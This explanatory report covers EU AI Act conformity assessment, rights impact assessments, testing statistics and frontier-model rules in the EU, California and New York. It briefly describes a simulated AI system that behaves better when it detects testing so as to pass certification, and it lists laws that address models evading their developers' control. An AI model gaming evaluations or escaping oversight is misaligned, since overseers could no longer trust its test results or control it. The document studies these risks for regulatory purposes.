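The method does not convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights, so a low rating for privacy cannot cancel a high one for discrimination, as it could under Canada's points system. The drawback is that ratings in words can depend on the assessor's judgement as much as numbers do. One assessor may call a tenth of applicants "medium" and another "low", and a reader cannot tell from the labels alone who is right. The column of reasons therefore matters more than the ratings, because an official can check whether a tenth of applicants really have short histories.

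The bank also has to decide which rights to rate. Rijo notes that the annex to the Commission's method gives examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argues that AI could affect others as well. A bank that rates only privacy and discrimination could miss, for example, disabled applicants who cannot use the online form. But requiring banks to write something about every right will probably produce a lot of boilerplate. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the exercise to a checklist "inherently dangerous".

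### How it differs from a data protection assessment

Banks already write a similar document, called a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires an organisation to carry out this assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Automated credit scoring is a standard example of such processing.

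| | Data protection assessment (GDPR) | Rights assessment (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
| Main question | Is this use of the data necessary and proportionate, and what risks does it create? | Who could the system harm in this setting, and what will the deployer do about it? |
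| What the authority receives | A request for consultation if a high risk would remain | The results in every case |
| Effect on the start date | The organisation must consult the authority before it starts if a high risk would remain | None |

The two overlap, because the GDPR assessment is supposed to cover all of a person's rights, not just privacy. Mantelero's note argues that in practice it seldom does, since assessors assess other rights using the categories of data protection. Suppose the loan model uses postcodes. A data protection officer will ask whether the bank needs them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The bank could answer these questions satisfactorily even if the postcodes lead the model to reject applicants from districts where an ethnic minority lives.

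The 2026 amendment allows the bank to refer to relevant parts of its GDPR assessment or copy them into the new one. This saves work, but if Mantelero is right about current practice, it will also carry over the old documents' narrow focus. He still thinks data protection officers are the best people for the job. In an interview with APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority, he said there are very few experts in rights assessments and that these officers can take on the role with the right training.

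The GDPR assessment is stronger than the AI Act's in one respect, because it can delay or prevent the launch. If it shows that a high risk would remain despite the bank's precautions, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, can extend that by six weeks, and can forbid the processing. The AI Act's assessment does not delay the launch, though it always goes to an authority.

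### When the bank becomes the provider

The division of duties between vendor and bank can change. Under Article 25, the bank takes over the provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the model.
- It makes a substantial modification to the model. This means a change that the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.
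- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A bank that retrains the loan model on its own customers could easily make a substantial modification without realising it. The new data might make the model more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups, and the vendor's test results would no longer describe the model in use. The vendor can avoid this by planning for retraining and describing the permitted changes in the manual. If the bank only puts its brand on the model, the bank and the vendor may agree by contract that the vendor keeps the duties.

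When the bank becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that version, but it must hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the bank technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that uses a general assistant to shortlist applicants despite such a prohibition therefore has no right to the information it needs for its new duties. This exception protects vendors from customers who ignore their instructions, but it also means that the employer probably cannot comply and should not use the assistant for this purpose.

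### When the vendor builds on someone else's model

The vendor may itself depend on another company. For example, its product might use an AI developer's large language model to read applicants' bank statements and sort their spending into categories for the scoring model to use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law then regulates the general-purpose model and the finished system separately. The developer has one set of duties for the model, and the vendor has another for the system.

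The vendor remains responsible for the finished system, although it did not train the language model and cannot inspect its training data. If the model misreads transfers to relatives abroad as gambling, immigrants will get lower scores, and the vendor has to find this out. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to make a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs in order to comply. The Act does not list what this must include. For the loan product, the vendor would want to know:

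- what kinds of text the developer trained the model on, and in which languages
- what failures the developer has found
- how well the model resists attempts to manipulate it through the text it reads
- when the developer will change or withdraw a version

If the developer replaces the model with a newer one, the vendor's accuracy figures may no longer hold, even if the new model is better in general. The vendor therefore needs either enough notice to repeat its tests or the right to keep using the old version for a while.

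Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A small vendor may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer, which could offer only its standard terms. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help, but neither side has to use them.

The vendor could instead sell an AI agent that gathers documents, corresponds with the applicant and proposes a decision, adapting its approach as it works. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after release in ways nobody can trace. The vendor's tests cover only the agent as sold, so they are of little use if it later behaves differently. On this view, the vendor would have to limit how far the agent can change, or at least record the changes in enough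 detail to reconstruct them.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The Act sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain after this work. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without naming who judges it. Before the sale, the vendor will usually make that judgement, and it has an interest in finding the risk acceptable.

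Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one, and 1,000 of them have short credit histories. The model wrongly rejects 360 (4%) of the applicants with long histories and 120 (12%) of those with short ones, so its overall error rate for these applicants is 4.8%. A vendor that had set a 5% limit on the overall error rate could sell the model, but one that had set an 8% limit for each group would have to improve it first. Both limits are thresholds set in advance, and the Act does not say which is appropriate.

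The usual defence of not fixing a threshold in law is that no single number could suit a loan model, an exam-marking system and a surgical robot. Legislators would also have had to choose a number before anyone knew what was achievable, and vendors might have stopped improving once they reached it. The Act instead makes vendors commit to thresholds, record their reasons and tell customers how accurate their systems are, so that a bank can compare products and an authority can challenge a weak standard.

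This is a good argument against a single numerical limit for all uses, but not against setting one for loans. A limit on the difference in error rates between groups of borrowers, for example, would leave vendors free to decide how to meet it. Technical standards or guidance could still set such a limit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announce further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Without a specific limit, a careful vendor may spend heavily to meet a stricter limit and then lose sales to a competitor that chose an easier one.

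### Do people overrule the machine?

The Act relies on human oversight for risks that remain after the vendor's other precautions. People tend to defer to computers, which is called automation bias, and Article 14 requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency. But a loan officer who is aware of it may still defer to the system.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far biased advice sways people. They asked 528 participants to choose job candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The candidates had comparable qualifications, and their names and memberships indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants chose without help, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either neutral or favoured one group.

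Participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor or unimportant. Having a human make the final decision therefore did little to remove the system's bias, even though the participants would probably have chosen fairly on their own.

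The participants in that online study were volunteers with no real job at stake and no employer to answer to, so professionals might be more careful. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

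Despite both results, oversight is still useful, because a loan officer can notice that an applicant's income is missing a zero. But the vendor's tests have to catch patterns across many files, such as lower scores for immigrants, before the bank uses the model.

How a company organises the review can also help. Wilson and colleagues found that participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. A bank could have its officers record their own view before seeing the score, or occasionally give them files with deliberately wrong scores and count how many they correct. Article 26 requires the bank to appoint competent people with the authority to disagree, but not to check whether they ever do.

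## Who checks that the duties were met

The software company that built the loan model also checks whether the model meets the AI Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration and can start selling the model without a review by an outside organisation. The same procedure applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and policing.

EU product law calls this step a conformity assessment. The provider carries it out alone under *internal control* (Annex VI of the AI Act), while Annex VII requires an independent notified body to do it. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) worked out which systems follow which procedure. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets organisations such as notified bodies.

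| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's safety law requires, often a notified body |

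### What the assessor looks at

Under internal control, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and compares the technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match that documentation.

A notified body checks much the same things, but it can demand further tests or run its own. After approving a system, it returns for periodic audits. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no equivalent of these audits. The loan model's vendor has to monitor the model after the sale but needs to assess its own procedures only once.

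Providers of biometric systems can normally choose any notified body as their private assessor. Article 43 of the Act (online edition at SpringLex, 2024) makes an exception for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The market surveillance authority assesses those systems instead.

AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added. This spares manufacturers a second assessment, but most of these laws are older than the AI Act, and their procedures suit physical goods better than software. Some let an assessor approve the product without auditing the manufacturer's quality management. That may be enough for a lift cable, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that inspecting a model once is of little use if it keeps learning after its sale, unless someone also examines how the company handles changes.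 The 2026 amendment should reduce this problem because it aligns the product procedure with the provider's other duties, which include quality management.

They also found a gap in the rules for custom-made medical devices. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessor, and medical-device law does not require one for most custom-made devices. Custom software that advises on treatment can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if a mistake could kill the patient.

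### The supply of assessors

An organisation that wants to become a notified body must show a national authority that it is competent and independent. The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these bodies, as its *Article 35* page shows. It is unclear how many bodies the member states had designated by early December 2026.

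Assessors appear to be scarce. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but legislators also acknowledged in the omnibus that member states were late in setting up their assessment systems.

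The European Union tried to speed up the process in that law. An organisation can now submit a single application for authorisation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this. Bodies already authorised under product laws may also assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. But that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for such products begin, so it helps only manufacturers who want an early assessment.

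The omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission may also be short of staff, as its unit for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The declaration, the CE mark and the register

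After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and must keep it for ten years. The declaration names the system, states that it meets the requirements and makes the provider responsible for that statement.

The provider then adds the CE mark, which can be digital if customers receive the system only as software. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the mark. A mark without a number means the provider assessed the system itself. Few loan applicants would see the mark or know what a missing number means.

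For most Annex III systems, the last step is an entry in the EU register. Systems for policing, migration and border control are listed in a section closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure are listed in national registers. Nobody has to approve an entry before the system is sold.

The CE mark does not protect a provider from lawsuits. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a completed assessment often does not show that a product meets every mandatory safety requirement, so providers should check what their procedure leaves out.

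### Three and a half years to the first standard

The Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy to be "appropriate", which leaves the provider a lot to interpret. Harmonised standards should turn such phrases into technical instructions. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request.

A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law only once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the system still falls short. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can sell a loan model without following them, but it then has to justify its own reading of the law.

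The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, the two organisations took exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. They decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote at the public consultation stage. In early 2026 the main drafts on risk, data, bias and cybersecurity had not yet reached that stage.

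The first standard published was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and says it applies to providers in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

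EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. A provider that follows it can presume that its procedures for design, testing and incidents are in order, but not that its loan model is accurate or treats immigrants fairly. In October 2026, CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards for accuracy and fairness.

Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. As long as neither exists for the technical requirements, they need an outside assessment by a notified body. When the delayed standards arrive, providers can choose self-assessment, known as internal control, so completing the standards will probably reduce the number of systems that an outsider examines.

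### A system that its makers certified themselves

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out self-assessment on a small system, the emotion-recognition software from RIOT. RIOT is an art installation in which a webcam films viewers' faces and their expressions change how a film continues. The original software was no longer maintained, so the team rebuilt its model and then improved it.

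They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, in place of the missing standards. The catalogue covers six areas, and they assessed two of them, reliability and fairness.

The rebuilt model had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and it was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. That accuracy seemed tolerable, but technical tests showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% expected if it could not tell the four emotions apart. The accuracy figure in the documentation did not show this. The photographs also had no labels for race, sex or age, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across these groups.

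The team enlarged the model, added more photographs and used other software to label them by race, sex and age.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | Not measured | 3.6 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 46% |

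The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the size of the improvement is approximate. Still, the catalogue's questions led to a better system, because the team would otherwise have had less reason to look for these faults.

The team concluded that the new model passed on reliability and fairness. It had exceeded their minimum accuracy of 60%, and they judged the gaps between men and women and between racial groups acceptable. They left the poor result for older people as a known limitation, because they could not find more photographs and older people were not the installation's main audience. They said this problem would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses. The team counted the model's increased confidence purely as an improvement, but its confidence is now about ten points higher than its accuracy, so it may have become overconfident.

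These choices are defensible for an art installation. But the people who built the model also decided which gaps mattered. They had no product to sell, whereas a company with customers waiting would have a stronger reason to call a weak result a known limitation.

Autischer and colleagues stress that their exercise does not amount to legal conformity. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance. They also had not set up the quality management and monitoring that the Act requires or completed its formal procedure. Because emotion recognition falls under biometrics in Annex III, a provider without harmonised standards to follow would need an assessment by a notified body, even after a careful self-assessment.

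### What a clean test can prove

Any assessor, inside or outside the company, has to decide how many tests are enough. Suppose part of the loan product reads applicants' payslips, and it fails when it gets the income wrong. The vendor runs 3,000 tests with no failures and wants to know how often the system could still fail.

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%. A system that fails more often is even less likely to pass every test, so if the system passes all 3,000, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

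To find the limit for any number of tests, set the chance of a perfect result to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Tests, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit the vendor can claim to about 1.6 failures in 1,000, and the vendor would need about 4,700 tests with only one failure to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. A system can also pass by luck, even at 95% confidence. If 20 vendors each had a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about one of them would get through 3,000 tests without a failure.

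The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 payslips came from salaried employees, but a tenth of the bank's applicants are self-employed and the system misreads 5% of their documents. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit the vendor claimed. Testing another 30,000 payslips from salaried employees would make the claim look stronger but would not reveal the problem.

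The tests must also be independent of one another. If the vendor makes 3,000 test files by slightly altering 100 real payslips, it learns little more than it would from 100 tests. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. That is easy with a misread payslip, but when the model rejects an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

### Certificates based on failure rates

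*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority should set a maximum failure probability for a high-risk system before anyone tests it. The authority would also set the range of conditions in which the limit applies, such as glare or a scratched lens for a car's camera. A statistical test would then determine whether the system stays within the limit.

Their method takes an input that the system handles correctly and creates many slightly altered versions of it. For each version, it records the highest confidence the system gives to a wrong answer. It uses the spread of these scores to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake, then averages the estimates over many inputs. The assessor needs only the system's outputs, so the company does not have to reveal how the model works. On small networks where the true probabilities could be calculated exactly,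 the estimates were within 1% of them.

The best part of Levy and Perl's proposal is that an authority would publicly decide how many missed pedestrians society will tolerate. This is a political question, and under the Act a company effectively answers it in its own risk file.

In their example, they apply aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation to an emergency braking system. Under the sampling formula they use, showing a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 quintillion images, even if the system made no mistakes. A limit of 1% would take about 23,000 images. They worked through this example on paper and have not certified a real system.

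The test also measures only whether small changes to an input cause mistakes. It does not measure fairness, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. A loan model that consistently gave immigrants low scores could pass easily because its answers would be stable. The method also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve once transformed, an assumption that often fails for language models given text with typos.

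deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, wants certificates to state more about what they cover. A certificate would apply to one exact version of a system and one declared mix of cases. It would state the maximum failure rate, the confidence behind that figure and an expiry date. If monitoring raised an alarm or the date passed, the company would have to switch to a fallback, such as human review.

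In his main example, an auditor tests 400 cases and certifies a failure rate below 5% if no more than 11 fail. He then simulated ways an unsafe system might pass.

| Problem | Result in the simulation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The company declares easier cases than it really handles | Systems over the limit passed 46% of the time, against 0.2% with an honest declaration | A penalty that grows with the gap between declared and actual cases |
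| The system can tell when it is under test and makes 60% fewer mistakes then | A system that really fails 6% of the time passed 74% of the time | The auditor secretly selects real cases in advance and checks them afterwards |
| The system works badly for 1% of users, failing 15% of their cases | It passed 85% of the time | Enough tests of that group, which takes about 31,200 cases in a random sample |

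All the data are artificial, so the percentages would differ for real systems. The third problem depends least on his assumptions, because a random sample of 400 cases contains about four people from a group that makes up 1% of users, and an assessor can learn almost nothing about the group from four cases. An assessor who wants to protect small groups has to look for their cases deliberately or use a very large sample.

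deVadoss contrasts his certificates with the EU's assessment, which he says has no expiry date. That is true of a provider's own declaration. But certificates from notified bodies do expire, after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products. Neither kind has to state a failure rate with a level of confidence.

### When an update makes a new system

A CE mark remains valid after an update unless the update is a *substantial modification*, an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. Retraining does not require one if the provider described it in advance and had it assessed with the original system.

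*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty using the example of a system that ranks emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the hospital receives many more older patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce age bias and introduces a new kind of explanation for the model's decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays the same, but clinicians find the explanations have become useless. Many of them think the system needs a new assessment, while the provider insists it is still the same system.

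Under the Act, the retraining alone might not count as a substantial change if the provider had planned for it. The new explanations probably count if nobody had planned them, because they affect whether doctors can interpret the output, which is one of the requirements. But the provider makes the first judgement, and a new assessment would take time and money. The provider can also present a month of changes as thirty small updates, none of which seems substantial.

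Ferrario suggests a stricter comparison, in which a system would remain the same only if it had the same function, had to meet the same requirements and met them equally well. Under a literal reading, even an improvement in accuracy would create a new system, which would discourage useful updates. A provider could avoid that by stating in advance how much each performance measure may change.

He also notes that the Act has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. In his example, the provider has sold the software to twelve institutions. If one hospital finds a dangerous fault in its modified copy, the authority has to work out whether the other eleven copies have the same fault.

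A single check before sale is even less informative for AI agents because their behaviour can change without an update. A recruitment agent might screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and write rejections, using outside software for each step. It may also store information from earlier tasks and act differently as a result. Nannini and colleagues report that, in early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on when such a change goes beyond what the provider planned. Under deVadoss's proposal, the certificate would cover the agent's model, tools and memory, and a change to any of them would end it. An agent that stores information as it works would then lose its certificate almost immediately, unless the certificate covered a defined range of memories instead of one fixed state.

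Repeating the assessment more often gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification in which some versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit. When the auditor used the same test each time, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the runs. Making the test stricter every round lowered this to 1%, but good versions passed only 21% of the time. He also tried a method that relaxes the test after each pass and tightens it after each refusal. It approved 92% of good versions, and few of the versions it approved were bad. This seems the better compromise for software that changes every month.

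### Self-assessment or an outside audit

The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and can test it during development, when faults are easiest to fix. The emotion-recognition team found the low confidence and the gaps in its data because it could rebuild the model and inspect every image. An outsider who came in at the end and saw only the documents might have accepted the 54% accuracy figure.

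Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a notified body (an outside assessor) can examine a system's training and test data and, as a last resort, the model's internal parameters. But it needs staff who can interpret them, and many companies compete for such people. If every hiring and credit tool needed an outside audit, providers might wait months for an assessor, and the delay would hurt small companies most.

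An outside audit also leaves the conflict of interest in place, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body. An assessor known for strictness may lose clients. Accreditation and public supervision limit this problem, and a notified body that approves dangerous systems can lose its authorisation. A company that assesses itself has no such authorisation to lose, although it remains legally responsible for its declaration.

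In the EU, lifts usually get an outside assessor and hiring tools do not, even though other checks on hiring tools are weaker. When a lift fails, people notice and investigators can examine the wreckage, but rejected applicants can rarely show that a hiring tool was biased. New York City requires an independent audit of the hiring tools its law covers.

Legislators gave a practical reason for this in the original Act. Product certifiers had little experience with AI outside physical products, so the Act limited their role at first. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other Annex III areas by delegated act, but that would do little good while assessors are scarce and the technical standards are unfinished. Until then, market surveillance authorities could get some of the benefit at much lower cost by retesting a random sample of systems that providers have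 approved themselves.

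## Duties triggered by what a model can do

An assessor can test a loan model against the purpose its vendor states. The developer of the underlying language model cannot state such a purpose, because a model that sorts bank statements can also explain a chemistry paper, write malicious code or look for weaknesses in the bank's network. The EU's list of high-risk uses does not cover models that are good at hacking, and criminals who use a model for hacking will not declare that purpose.

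Use-based rules also make the wrong companies responsible for testing for such dangers. Thousands of companies build products on the same few models. If each of them had to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, they would all repeat a difficult test that most lack the expertise and access to run, while the model's developer can run it once. The EU, California, New York and the White House have therefore written rules for the model itself, whatever people use it for.

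### Computing power, revenue and test results

Lawmakers would ideally measure danger directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Most of these laws instead count the computing operations used in training. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before it starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> that California and New York use.

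Both states also count later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If the developer uses another 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for this training, the total reaches 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the state laws apply.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The provider notifies, and the Commission can disagree |
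| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | The developer |
| US order of June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | The director of the National Security Agency |

Computing power is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, because as training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. New York's original law covered some distilled models, but legislators removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

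The revenue test exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and still be exempt from most of the state duties.

A capability test comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but a company learns whether the rule applies only after it has paid to train the model. California's legislature recognized this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

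### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The AI Act uses the term *systemic risk* for the dangers of general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses this risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for example because very many businesses use the model.

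Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties are as general as those for high-risk systems, but here the Commission did not wait for technical standards. In July 2025 it published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that developers can sign and use to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies.

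Under the safety chapter, a developer needs two main documents. Its Safety and Security Framework explains how it assesses risks in general and how much risk it will accept. A Model Report applies the framework to one model and gives the test results and the reasons the remaining risk is acceptable. Every report has to consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

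The framework must also name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: oversight of risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, because a safety team that has to ask the product team for computing power may not finish its tests before the launch.

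The AI Office receives both documents, and the Model Report is normally due by the day of release. The developer must usually also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar model already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. Nobody has to approve the result, so the developer may release the model on the day it sends the report.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and require changes, although its evaluation team was still small that summer.

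### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California relies more on publicity. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is about *catastrophic risk*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

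- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they look for such risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

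The law does not set a limit on risk or require outside evaluation, and a company that used no outside evaluators can report that. A company complies by following the framework it publishes, even a weak one, and violates the law if it misses a step, so it has a reason to avoid strict commitments. The legislature presumably expected public criticism to push companies toward stricter ones.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public disclosures with the EU's approach, in which developers disclose directly to regulators. Publication lets researchers and rivals compare what a company promised with what it did. But SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the published version may omit the most useful details about a dangerous ability. The EU's regulator can see more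 of this information, although the public there sees less than in California.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed a requirement for annual independent audits and a ban on large developers releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, the required framework and transparency report now closely follow California's.

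New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise the law and can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the office does not learn from the statement whether the model is safe.

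### The order of June 2026

The federal government had only voluntary arrangements to build on. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader process. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes these steps:

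1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
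4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, against attack.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

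Every step in the order is voluntary for the developer. By its own terms, the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, though some bills in Congress would let officials block a release. The order also does not require a developer to fix what the government finds. It therefore has a trigger and a check but imposes no ex-ante duty.

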